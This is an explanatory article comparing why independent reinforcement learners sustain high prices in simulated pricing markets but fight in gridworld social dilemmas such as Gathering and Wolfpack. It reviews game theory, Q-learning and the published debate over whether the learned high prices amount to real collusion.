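# Why learning algorithms collude in repeated pricing games but defect in gridworld social dilemmas

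## What are the two kinds of experiment, and how do they differ?

An independent learner is an algorithm that improves its behaviour by trial and error, from its own rewards alone, and treats any other players as part of its environment. Since the 1990s researchers have put several such learners into one game and watched what they settle on. Economists mostly let them set prices in simulated markets. Computer scientists often let them move around gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where they collect resources that the others want too. Both kinds of game tempt every player to do something that pays at once but leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Giving in to the temptation is defecting, and holding back is cooperating. (For firms, cooperating means keeping prices up, which is good for the firms and bad for their customers.)

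The two kinds of experiment have produced opposite results. In the standard pricing experiment, two learners earned average profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). In the first gridworld experiment, learners competing for scarce apples began knocking each other out of the game, though less often where apples were plentiful (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*).

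Later papers tend to omit the second half of that gridworld finding. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) summarizes the 2017 result as independent learners converging to defection, which is a stronger claim than Leibo and colleagues made. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite the same 2017 paper as evidence that learning algorithms cooperate. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) states more carefully that independent learners adapting at the same time often end in mutual defection unless somebody changes the rewards. The contrast between pricing games and gridworlds is therefore a difference in tendencies, but it is still odd because the two games pose nearly the same problem on paper.

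### The dilemma that both games contain

That problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though both would get more if both cooperated.

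These payoffs come from Leibo and colleagues, who separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the desire to get 4 by exploiting a cooperator instead of 3 by cooperating, and fear is the desire to get 1 from mutual defection instead of 0 from being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, but a game needs only one to count as a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other (here 3 a round against an average of 2).

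In a pricing game, a firm defects by undercutting its rival. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the competitive price gives each firm a margin of about 47 percent over cost, and the margin would be about twice that if both charged the monopoly price. But when one firm charges the monopoly price, the other earns the most in that round by charging less.

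The gridworld is harder to describe in this form. In Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from play for a set number of time steps. Hitting the rival earns no points, but removing them leaves more apples for the shooter. To identify the underlying game, Leibo and colleagues took learners trained where apples were plentiful, which seldom fired, and learners trained where apples were scarce, which fired often. They paired these learners in every combination and averaged their scores into a two-by-two payoff table. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Greed here means the chance to take all the apples, and fear means the risk of being removed from play.

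### Why repetition changes the answer, and why that is not enough

If the players meet only once, each does best to defect. If they meet repeatedly, with no known last round, what a player does now can affect how the other treats it later. How much that later treatment matters to the player depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) points out that γ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another round.

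The simplest strategy that exploits repetition is the grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. The idea goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, and the strategy sometimes carries Friedman's name. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating collects 3 every round, with each later round discounted:

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1−γ)

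A player who defects now collects 4 once, and then 1 in every round after that, since the other player never cooperates again:

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1−γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1−γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1−γ). Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, which holds when γ is at least 1/3. At γ = 0.9, cooperating earns a discounted total of 30 and defecting earns 13, while at γ = 0.2 defecting earns more, 4.25 against 3.75. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once the other player has switched to it, a player who went back to cooperating would earn 0 a round instead of the 1 from defecting.

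So cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game for any reasonably patient pair of players. Calvano and colleagues put the minimum discount factor for this at about 0.4 in their market and ran their main experiments at 0.95. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. These values are not quite comparable, since a round of pricing is a complete act of competition, while a gridworld step may be only a quarter turn. Even so, impatience alone is unlikely to explain the gridworld result.

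But the repeated game has many other equilibria. In their survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) describe the folk theorem, a classic result that a wide range of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium if players are patient enough. Defecting in every round forever is an equilibrium at every value of γ. Theory therefore allows both of the outcomes that the experimenters found, but does not determine which will occur.

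The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't mean that a learner will find it. The grim-trigger calculation assumes a rival that already punishes defection, but when both players start from nothing, the rival at first acts more or less at random. If the rival cooperates half the time whatever the learner does, defection is never punished. Cooperating earns 1.5 a round on average and defecting earns 2.5, so the learner first learns to defect. Bertrand and colleagues make this exact for a learner that plays against a copy of itself. If both sides always randomise evenly, "always defect" is the only policy consistent with the learner's own estimates.

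Calvano and colleagues gave their pricing algorithms that same lesson at the start by setting the initial estimates to the profits each price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. These estimates therefore don't favour cooperation, so whatever raises the algorithms' prices has to happen during learning.

### How a Q-learner learns

Reinforcement learning methods learn from reward by trial and error. At each step the learner observes a state s (whatever it knows about its situation), chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. It tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, possibly with some randomness.

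Both teams used forms of Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state: the long-run value of taking that action now and acting as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the one estimate it has just tested:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The square bracket holds the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that evidence.

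Take γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and a learner in the prisoner's dilemma whose state is what both players did last round. Both cooperated, and the learner currently estimates the value of defecting at 20. It defects and receives 4. Suppose the other player now defects forever, and the learner already values the resulting state at 10, which is what 1 point a round is worth in the long run. The new evidence is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 13 and lands on 19.3. The reward of 4 gave no sign of punishment. The punishment lowered the estimate entirely through the value of the next state, and only because the learner had already learned that this state was bad. Even then, one visit to this cell (one pairing of a state with an action) barely shifted the estimate.

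A table for this game has four states and two actions, so 8 cells. The table in the pricing experiment has 3,375. Learning takes a long time because each step updates only one cell and every cell needs many visits. In the gridworld the state is an image, and no table could hold a row for every possible image. Leibo and colleagues therefore used deep Q-networks. A neural network takes in the image and outputs one estimate per action, and it is trained on a constantly updated store of recent experience. The correction has the same form as the formula above, but adjusting the network's weights for one image also changes its estimates for others.

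A learner that always chose the action it currently rates best might never try a better one. Learners therefore usually pick a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and the best-rated action otherwise. Calvano and colleagues started ε at 1 and shrank it exponentially towards zero, and they observed that strategies settled only when exploration had nearly ended. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1 to 0.1 and kept it there, so even late in training their learners still chose one action in ten at random.

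### What a second learner does to the first

For a single learner in a world with fixed rules, Q-learning comes with a guarantee. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, its estimates converge to the true values and its best-rated actions become the best ones. With a second learner in the game, this guarantee is gone. Albrecht and colleagues write out the reason, which for two players comes to this:

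P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Here T gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions, π₂ is player 2's policy, and the sum is over player 2's actions. The left-hand side gives the transition probabilities player 1 faces, which are T averaged over player 2's current policy. T stays fixed, but π₂ changes as player 2 learns, so the probabilities player 1 faces change too. Such an environment is called non-stationary.

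The prisoner's dilemma again illustrates the size of the effect. If the rival cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns an average of 3p this round and defecting earns 1 + 3p. When p drifts from 0.9 to 0.2, both averages fall by 2.1, and the learner's stored estimates are out of date. The learner's own changes in behavior make the rival's estimates outdated in the same way.

People knew about this difficulty early on. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, warned that training two Q-learners together has no mathematical justification and is prone to "locking up", where both stop learning too soon at a point that suits neither to leave. Littman tried it anyway, in a toy soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. One of the resulting players won 76 percent of its games against a hand-built opponent, and then none at all against an opponent that Littman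 had trained specifically to beat it. (Soccer is a game of pure conflict, so this is no evidence about cooperation. It does show how little a good score against one opponent implies about the next.)

Later researchers have mostly accepted the problem. Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms run and checked afterwards whether each had ended on a best response to the other. Leibo and colleagues called non-stationarity "a feature, not a bug", since they wanted to describe what such learners do, not design better ones. Bichler and colleagues report that learning in games may cycle, diverge or turn chaotic, and that no comprehensive theory predicts when. In both experiments, then, nobody could have predicted the outcome from the payoffs, so researchers had to observe it and then explain it.

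### One definition that covers both games

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state based on the current state and all players' actions, and a reward for each player. It is called Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Littman introduced the definition to reinforcement learning. Leibo and colleagues add an observation function, which determines how much of the state each player sees.

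A repeated game is the special case with only one state. Every round offers the same actions and payoffs, and nothing about the market carries over to the next round. A learner that is always in the same state cannot react to its rival's earlier prices, so it cannot punish. Calvano and colleagues therefore gave each algorithm a memory of one round, using the last pair of prices as the state. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states.

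Each of the pricing game's 225 states is just the pair of prices the two firms charged in the last round, so the game can move from any state to any other in one round. A given pair of prices earns the same profits in every state. Last round's prices matter only because the firms' strategies respond to them. After a price cut, the firms can return to the old high prices in the next round and earn the same profits as before.

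In Gathering, past actions affect the current state, which includes where the players stand, which way they face, which apples are on the map and who is out of play. An eaten apple is gone until it grows back, whatever the other player's strategy. Defection also temporarily takes away the victim's ability to respond. A player removed by the beam can do nothing until it returns to the game, and then it still has to find its target, whereas a firm that loses customers to a price cut can respond in the next round.

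A player in Gathering also cooperates through its behavior over hundreds of steps, by collecting apples and rarely firing its beam, rather than by choosing a single "cooperate" action. It is therefore the whole policy that is more or less cooperative. Leibo and colleagues called games of this kind sequential social dilemmas, and "gridworld social dilemma" is a plainer term for those played on a grid. They measured cooperation by how often a player used the beam while both players were in the game, so the main comparison is between a profit figure for the pricing games and a rate of beam use for Gathering.

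### The two experiments side by side

| | Standard pricing experiment (Calvano and colleagues) | First gridworld experiment, Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Last round's two prices: 225 states | Players' positions and directions, apples on the map, who is out of play; each learner receives a colour image of 16 × 21 squares |
| Actions | 15 prices, from slightly below competitive to slightly above monopoly | 8: step in four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, stand still |
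| View of the rival | Exact price from last round, every round | Only while the rival is inside the image; no memory of earlier images |
| Delay between act and harm | None: a price cut takes customers in the same round | Two beam hits first; the loss then builds up as missed apples |
| Change in the stage game | None: same prices, same profits every round | Constant: apples disappear and regrow, players leave and return |
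| Randomness | Fixed demand; exploration fades to almost nothing | Fixed delays for apples and players to return; exploration never drops below 0.1 in training |
| Training length | About 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings, ending once strategies hold still for 100,000 rounds | 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 |
| Algorithm | Q-learning with a table of 3,375 cells | Deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units |

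The two experiments differ in every row of the table, so comparing them alone cannot show which row, or combination of rows, explains the different outcomes. If each row had just two settings, there would be 256 possible experiments, of which the table contains two.

The algorithms are closely related, so the difference between them seems less important than some of the others. The gridworld learners also had far more steps to train on, but a step is much smaller than a round, and it is hard to say how many steps of wandering, turning and aiming equal one pricing decision. Some of the differences are also linked. Replacing the 225 states with images rules out a lookup table and so forces a change of algorithm. Letting players remove each other changes the delay, the stage game and the chance to retaliate at once.

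Both teams varied single features of their own game. Calvano and colleagues made demand random and added more firms, while Leibo and colleagues changed the size of the network and the discount factor. These runs are very useful because they hold everything else constant, but each modified game still has nearly all the features in its original column of the table.

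## How do learning algorithms come to hold prices above the competitive level?

High prices in a simulated market can have two causes. The algorithms setting prices may have learned that a price cut is unprofitable because it sets off a price war, or they may have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. Many economists call only the first case collusion. Since prices alone can't distinguish the two cases, Calvano and colleagues spent much of their study examining the algorithms' strategies, and other researchers still dispute how to interpret those strategies.

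### How high the prices went

In the simulated market each firm sells its own version of a product, at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy from one firm, from the other, or not at all, and their shares follow the logit formula, a standard model of demand:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here q₁ is firm 1's share of customers, p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. Calvano and colleagues set μ at 0.25, so the cheaper firm takes many of its rival's customers but not all.

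Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, put the competitive price in this market at 1.47 and the monopoly price at 1.93. Each firm earns 0.223 a round if both charge the competitive price and 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price. If one firm drops to the competitive price while the other stays at the monopoly price, the firm that cut earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. The four numbers have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. The profit gain Δ puts any outcome on a scale between the two prices:

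Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A session consists of two algorithms that learn side by side until their strategies stop changing. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates with 100 speeds at which exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. The average Δ was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid. They studied one combination more closely, with a learning rate α of 0.15 and an exploration rate that halves about every 173,000 rounds. Δ averaged 85 percent there, which means a profit of about 0.32 a round, or 44 percent more than under competition.

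Although the two firms started out identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, each firm settled on a constant price, but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two rounds.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the firms were making a mistake by holding one firm's final strategy fixed, computing the best possible reply to it, and comparing that reply with what the other firm did. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing a best reply at the prices they actually charged, so these sessions had ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Across all sessions in the representative setting, firms lost on average only 0.2 percent of their profits by not playing the best reply. The equilibrium sessions were just as profitable as the others. If high prices came mainly from mistakes, profits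 should have been lower in the sessions where firms made none.

The strategies were further from optimal in states that never came up in play. A firm's strategy sets a price for each of the 225 possible states, and very few pairs of firms had strategies that were best replies to each other in every state.

### What happens after a forced price cut

If a high price is a firm's best reply to its rival's strategy, the firm must lose something by cutting that price. To find out what, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of firms that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue with their learned strategies.

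In the sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, one firm was forced to cut its price to 1.51. In the next round, the rival lowered its own price by 13 percent, to about 1.54, and the firm that had cut, now free to choose again, charged about the same. In most sessions, both firms returned to their old prices after 5 to 7 rounds. The firm that cut earned more in the round of the cut but less in the rounds that followed, and lost about 3 percent of its discounted profits overall. Across all sessions, more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

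When the forced cut was small, say from 1.78 to 1.66, both firms went below 1.66 in the next round before they came back up. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. Even the firm that made the cut lowered its price again in that round, although its rival's last price was still high, which only makes sense if its estimates already included the price war to come.

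The punishment was mild, with prices staying well above the competitive level even at their lowest. The firms always resumed cooperating, so Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger, in which a single price cut ends cooperation permanently. They attribute this to exploration. While both algorithms are still trying random prices, accidental cuts are frequent, and a pair using a grim trigger would be stuck at low prices until both firms' random experiments happened to end the punishment. In 92 percent of sessions, the firms returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 states.

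Across the grid of settings, harsher punishment had a correlation of 0.76 with higher profit gains. This is consistent with punishment keeping prices high, but more thorough exploration could also increase both punishment and profit.

### Impatient firms and new partners

Punishment can deter only a firm that cares about later rounds. Calvano and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with less patient firms. As γ fell, the profit gain fell with it, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at γ = 0.35. Even 16 percent makes the remaining effect look larger than it was. The 15 allowed prices don't include the exact competitive price, and two firms that charged the nearest price above it would already show a gain of about 12 percent. (Firms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also earned little more than that.)

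When γ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that lowering γ also affects how the algorithms learn. The relative weight of new information in the estimates is about α(1 − γ), which rises from 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 to 0.0975 at γ = 0.35. At the higher weight, an algorithm loses much of what it learned earlier, and it does so while its rival is still experimenting.

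The fall in profits is what one would expect if punishment holds prices up, but it isn't conclusive, because impatience also makes the learning task easier. A very short-sighted firm needs to know little more than what each price earns this round, so it should notice a profitable price cut sooner.

The rematching test is harder to explain away. Calvano and colleagues split up trained pairs, gave each algorithm a new partner, and switched exploration off. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. But the algorithms kept updating their estimates, and the profit gain recovered, settling somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

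The algorithms had learned strategies that worked almost only with one particular partner. Each pair had settled on its own usual prices and had learned to cut prices after nearly any others. A firm whose old partner always charged 1.78 will therefore cut its price when a new partner charges 1.85, and the new partner will respond with a cut of its own. The drop in earnings also rules out the simplest mistake, in which a firm charges a high price whatever its rival does, because two such firms would have earned as much with new partners as with old ones.

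### Firms that take turns

Both firms in this market set their prices simultaneously. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had them take turns, so each price lasts two rounds and the rival sees it before replying. The products are identical, so the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Firms choose from seven prices evenly spaced from 0 to 1, costs are zero, and the monopoly price is 0.5. Each firm's state is the rival's current price, so its table has only 49 cells. When a firm updates a cell, it adds up its profit this round, its profit next round after the rival has replied, and the discounted value of its profits from its own next turn on.

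The competitive outcome is less obvious here because firms that take turns undercutting each other can create cycles, in which the price falls step by step until one firm raises its price sharply and the fall begins again. Klein used the most competitive of these cycles as the benchmark. Each firm earns about 0.061 per round in that cycle, compared with 0.125 under joint monopoly.

Klein ran the game 1,000 times, for 500,000 rounds each. In 667 runs, both firms earned more than the benchmark and neither could have done better against the other's final strategy. Klein calls these collusive equilibria, and 241 of them reached the joint-monopoly profit. In those 241 runs, Klein forced one firm to cut its price. Prices spiralled down, that firm lost more than it had gained from the cut, and prices returned to the monopoly level after a few rounds. The runs that did not reach equilibrium generally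 ended in price cycles, which became more common with a finer price grid.

In each of Klein's runs, the price jumps straight back up after the cut. The jumps come at different times, so the price averaged over runs seems to climb back gradually. The price paths that Calvano and colleagues report are mostly averages too, which is a reason to read them with some care.

### The case against calling it collusion

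Den Boer and colleagues take this point much further, arguing that an average over 1,000 sessions could hide many in which the rival never responded to the price cut. To see what individual pairs of algorithms had learned, they limited the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. A strategy is then a choice of price after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Each firm has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 possible pairs, few enough to check every one.

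At γ = 0.95, once exploration is low, exactly three of these pairs are equilibria: both firms always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play Pavlov. A firm playing Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. If one of two Pavlov firms cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one.

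Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in this small market. About 41 percent of the pairs ended up playing Pavlov, 2.4 percent grim trigger and 3.6 percent always defect. The other 53 percent or so ended in combinations of strategies that are not equilibria. By the end, both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. Pavlov and grim-trigger pairs can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so the rest must come from the non-equilibrium pairs, in which at least one firm could have done better by changing its strategy.

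That is a substantial share, but the standard is strict. Den Boer and colleagues require a best reply after every possible previous round, including those that never occur, while Calvano and colleagues' figure of one half covers only the prices that the firms charged. Some of the 53 percent may therefore have made mistakes that did not reduce their profits.

The small market also explains why high prices take so long to appear. A rival that still picks many of its prices at random cannot punish reliably. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate drops below 0.52, and Pavlov only below 0.29. In their runs, the rate fell below these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 rounds. Until then, more and more pairs were learning to always defect. Pavlov pairs began to spread only after round 12,308, as the calculation predicted.

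They also question the forced price cut as a test of collusion. In their counterexample, two firms, A and B, both charge the low price only in the round after A alone has cut, and the high price at all other times. If A is forced to cut, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price, and A has lost money by cutting. Two Pavlov firms would produce exactly the same prices. But neither firm responds if B cuts, so B could undercut A in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. The high price therefore depends on B's mistake in not undercutting.

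The example is right, and it means that a price path alone proves little. But it seems unlikely to describe most of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues ran. Their two firms were interchangeable, so in lopsided pairs like this one, the forced cut should have fallen on the unpunished firm about half the time and been profitable. Since more than 95 percent of cuts were unprofitable, such pairs can hardly have made up more than about a tenth of sessions. Half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, with an average Δ of 85 percent. A price that far above the competitive one is a best reply only if a cut would lower later profits, so cuts must have had that effect in those sessions.

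Den Boer and colleagues also question whether a firm would ever want to use this algorithm. At γ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to its discounted profits, but learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. In the first 165 rounds the firms price almost entirely at random. Their profit gain, measured on discounted profits, is still about 50 percent, but only because most of the 15 allowed prices lie above the competitive one. With a range of prices centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22 percent less than competitive pricing.

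A Q-learner's rival could also do better with another algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, which keeps a running score for each price and picks high-scoring prices more often, without taking the rival's past prices into account. When firms were very patient (γ = 0.9999), a firm facing a Q-learner had a discounted profit gain of 62 percent with Exp3, compared with 49 percent with Q-learning. The Q-learner facing Exp3 had a gain of 26 percent.

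These are good reasons to doubt that firms would adopt such a slow and exploitable algorithm, and they matter for competition policy. They matter less for comparing pricing games with gridworlds, because researchers chose the algorithms in both settings and the comparison is meant to explain what behavior those algorithms end up learning.

### Locked in by what the firms never tried

Calvano and co-authors later distinguished genuine from spurious collusion in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). As *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) summarizes the terms, collusion is genuine when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious when the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. The distinction doesn't settle the disagreement with den Boer and colleagues, but it narrows it to how many sessions belong to each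 kind, since both can occur in the same market.

Chica and colleagues prove that the spurious kind is possible and that it can last forever. Their model allows any number of firms, each with its own Q-table, and any finite list of prices. The firms experiment until a fixed deadline and from then on always charge the price with the highest estimate. High prices are permanent if two conditions hold at the deadline:

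- The high price has the highest estimate, both after the last round of experimentation and after a round in which every firm charged the high price.
- After a round in which every firm charged the high price, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever.

In the two-price market with γ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. Suppose that, after a round of high prices, each firm estimates the value of charging the high price at 6 and of cutting at 5. Both firms charge the high price, and their estimate of its value rises towards 6.75. The estimate for cutting stays at 5, because a Q-learner updates only the price that it has just charged. If the rival would never respond, permanent undercutting would be worth 0.3679/0.05, or about 7.36, but neither firm will ever discover this.

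The second condition matters because an estimate can also start too high. If the firms initially valued the high price at 8 and cutting at 7, they would begin by charging the high price, but their estimate of its value would fall towards 6.75. Once it fell below 7, they would cut.

A second theorem from Chica and colleagues shows how the estimates can get that way. Every estimate starts at zero, and there is some chance that every firm picks the high price in every round of experimentation. In that case the estimates for undercutting are still zero at the deadline because no firm has tried it, and the firms keep charging the high price without any punishment or threat.

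The proof guarantees only a tiny chance that the firms lock into a price above the competitive level. For two firms and 15 prices, this guaranteed chance is at most 1 in 50,625, since each firm must pick the right price out of 15 in each of the first two rounds, when it has no preference yet. The true chance may be much larger, because the proof counts only one route to lock-in, but the theorem shows only that lock-in can happen, not how often. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the firms could lock into that instead.

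Lock-in and punishment can also occur together. If the tables happen to contain a grim trigger when experimentation ends, the firms charge the high price forever and would punish any price cut, though no firm ever makes one. This is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. If the tables instead prescribe the high price after every possible round, Chica and colleagues call it naive collusion, and it is an equilibrium only if charging the high price is also an equilibrium of the single-round game.

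Whether punishment or inexperience better explains the firms' low estimates for price cuts depends on how long they experiment. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration the firms have revised these estimates many times, so a low estimate then reflects punishment they have met rather than a lack of experience. In the representative setting of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone led to about 20 visits to each cell, so the firms had certainly tried undercutting. Complete ignorance is therefore not a good explanation of these results, but the estimates could still be out of date, because many of the trials came early, against a rival that was still pricing at random.

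### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without threats and without anyone failing to optimize. Both sides so far have assumed that high prices require one or the other.

The model has two sellers who start at different times. The first commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much, on average, as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm. It may even draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, a strategy that cannot contain a threat because it does not respond to anything the first seller does.

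A small example shows why prices nevertheless stay high. Suppose production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all of them. The second seller randomly charges 1 half the time and 0.45 the other half. The first seller can charge 0.44 and always win, which earns 0.44 a round, or charge 0.99 and win half the time, which earns 0.495. So it learns to charge 0.99. The second seller then makes all its sales at 0.45 and earns 0.225 a round on average. Customers pay about 0.72 on average, while ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

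Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something similar happens when the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm, as long as the second seller earns at least what random pricing would bring. Both sellers then get a fixed share of the monopoly profit. In their numerical results, the price is at least 74 percent of the monopoly price. If the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret condition, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution such that neither seller gains by switching to any other algorithm. This pair of algorithms is a Nash equilibrium with high prices, and neither algorithm contains a threat.

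It is debatable whether the threat has gone, because the first seller still adapts and would lower its prices if the second started charging low prices all the time. But this is ordinary learning, which a rule against programs that punish rivals would not prohibit.

The result depends on one seller adapting while the other keeps to a settled policy. When both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favour whichever price has done best on average so far, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices converge to the competitive level, at least where the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Their theorem therefore cannot explain high prices between two Q-learners that start together and learn at the same pace. It does mean that high profits and a lack of obvious mistakes do not establish that firms are punishing each other.

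### What this leaves to explain about gridworlds

If the pricing algorithms really do punish defection, they have solved the prisoner's dilemma in the way theory suggests, and the question is why gridworld learners don't do the same. In that case, the obvious candidates are gridworld features that make punishment difficult, such as agents being out of play after an attack or not seeing who took the apples.

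If the high prices are spurious, the pricing algorithms have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable, whereas the gridworld learners do discover that removing a rival with a beam increases their reward. The gridworld learners are then in a sense the better learners, and one would have to explain why the beam's benefit is easier to discover than the price cut's. Part of the reason might be that the learners in Gathering never stop exploring, so they keep finding chances to defect. When den Boer and colleagues fixed the exploration rate at 0.1 in their two-price market, fewer pairs ended up colluding.

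In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the evidence points mostly to real punishment. Forced price cuts were rarely profitable, and half of the sessions ended in equilibrium at high prices. The evidence from the two-price market is much more mixed. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every high price in this literature reflects learned cooperation that gridworld learners have failed to match.

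It is similarly unclear why gridworld players rarely fired where apples were plentiful. Each player might retaliate if attacked, neither may have learned what the beam is good for, or there may just be little to fight over. As with the forced price cut, an experimenter could take two trained players that rarely fire, make one fire for a while, and check whether the other fires back and whether the attack increased the attacker's reward.

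## What do independent learners do in gridworld social dilemmas?

Whether learners fight in Gathering depends heavily on how long an eaten apple takes to grow back and how long a player hit by the beam stays out of the game. Leibo and colleagues varied both settings and found that learners fired more when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of firing did change with further training, it almost always rose.

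### Why scarcity leads to fighting

A rough calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every 2 steps. If one apple grows every step, both players can pick at full speed, and removing the rival gains nothing. If one apple grows every 4 steps, suppose the players split them evenly. Removing the rival for 40 steps then brings 5 extra apples, while removing it for 4 steps brings half an apple. If the shooter spends 10 steps aiming instead of eating, it gives up 1.25 apples, so only the 40-step removal leaves it with more apples.

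Leibo and colleagues explain peaceful play at very high abundance the same way. Apples grow back faster than one player can collect them, so players have no motive to defect. This explanation does not involve retaliation. Peaceful play is an exception to the rule that gridworld learners end up defecting, but players face no dilemma when apples are that plentiful.

The payoff tables support this reading. Leibo and colleagues estimated a separate table for every combination of regrowth time and removal time, and some of the tables were not social dilemmas.

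The others were mostly prisoner's dilemmas, in which players defect out of fear as well as greed. Two players who shoot each other both lose time, but they tend to take turns removing each other, so each spends some time alone with the apples. A player that never shoots back gets no time alone and does worse than if it had fought, so fear gives it a reason to shoot. If mutual shooting were the worst outcome, the game would be Chicken, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating.

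### Hunting together in Wolfpack

Learners cooperate more in Wolfpack, the second game that Leibo and colleagues built. Two learners play wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers. Hunting alone counts as defecting, and the measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves present at a capture.

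This number rose as the bonus for joint captures grew and as the capture distance increased. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Some pairs met first and then hunted together. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner before attacking, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

It is less clear that these wolves overcame a temptation to defect. The payoff tables for Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, but also stag hunts. In the stag hunt that Leibo and colleagues use as their example, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets only 3. Joint hunting is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round and needs no threat of punishment to sustain it. Raising the bonus makes joint hunting more common, but it also makes hunting alone less tempting. The pricing algorithms, by contrast, faced a rival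 they could profitably undercut in every round.

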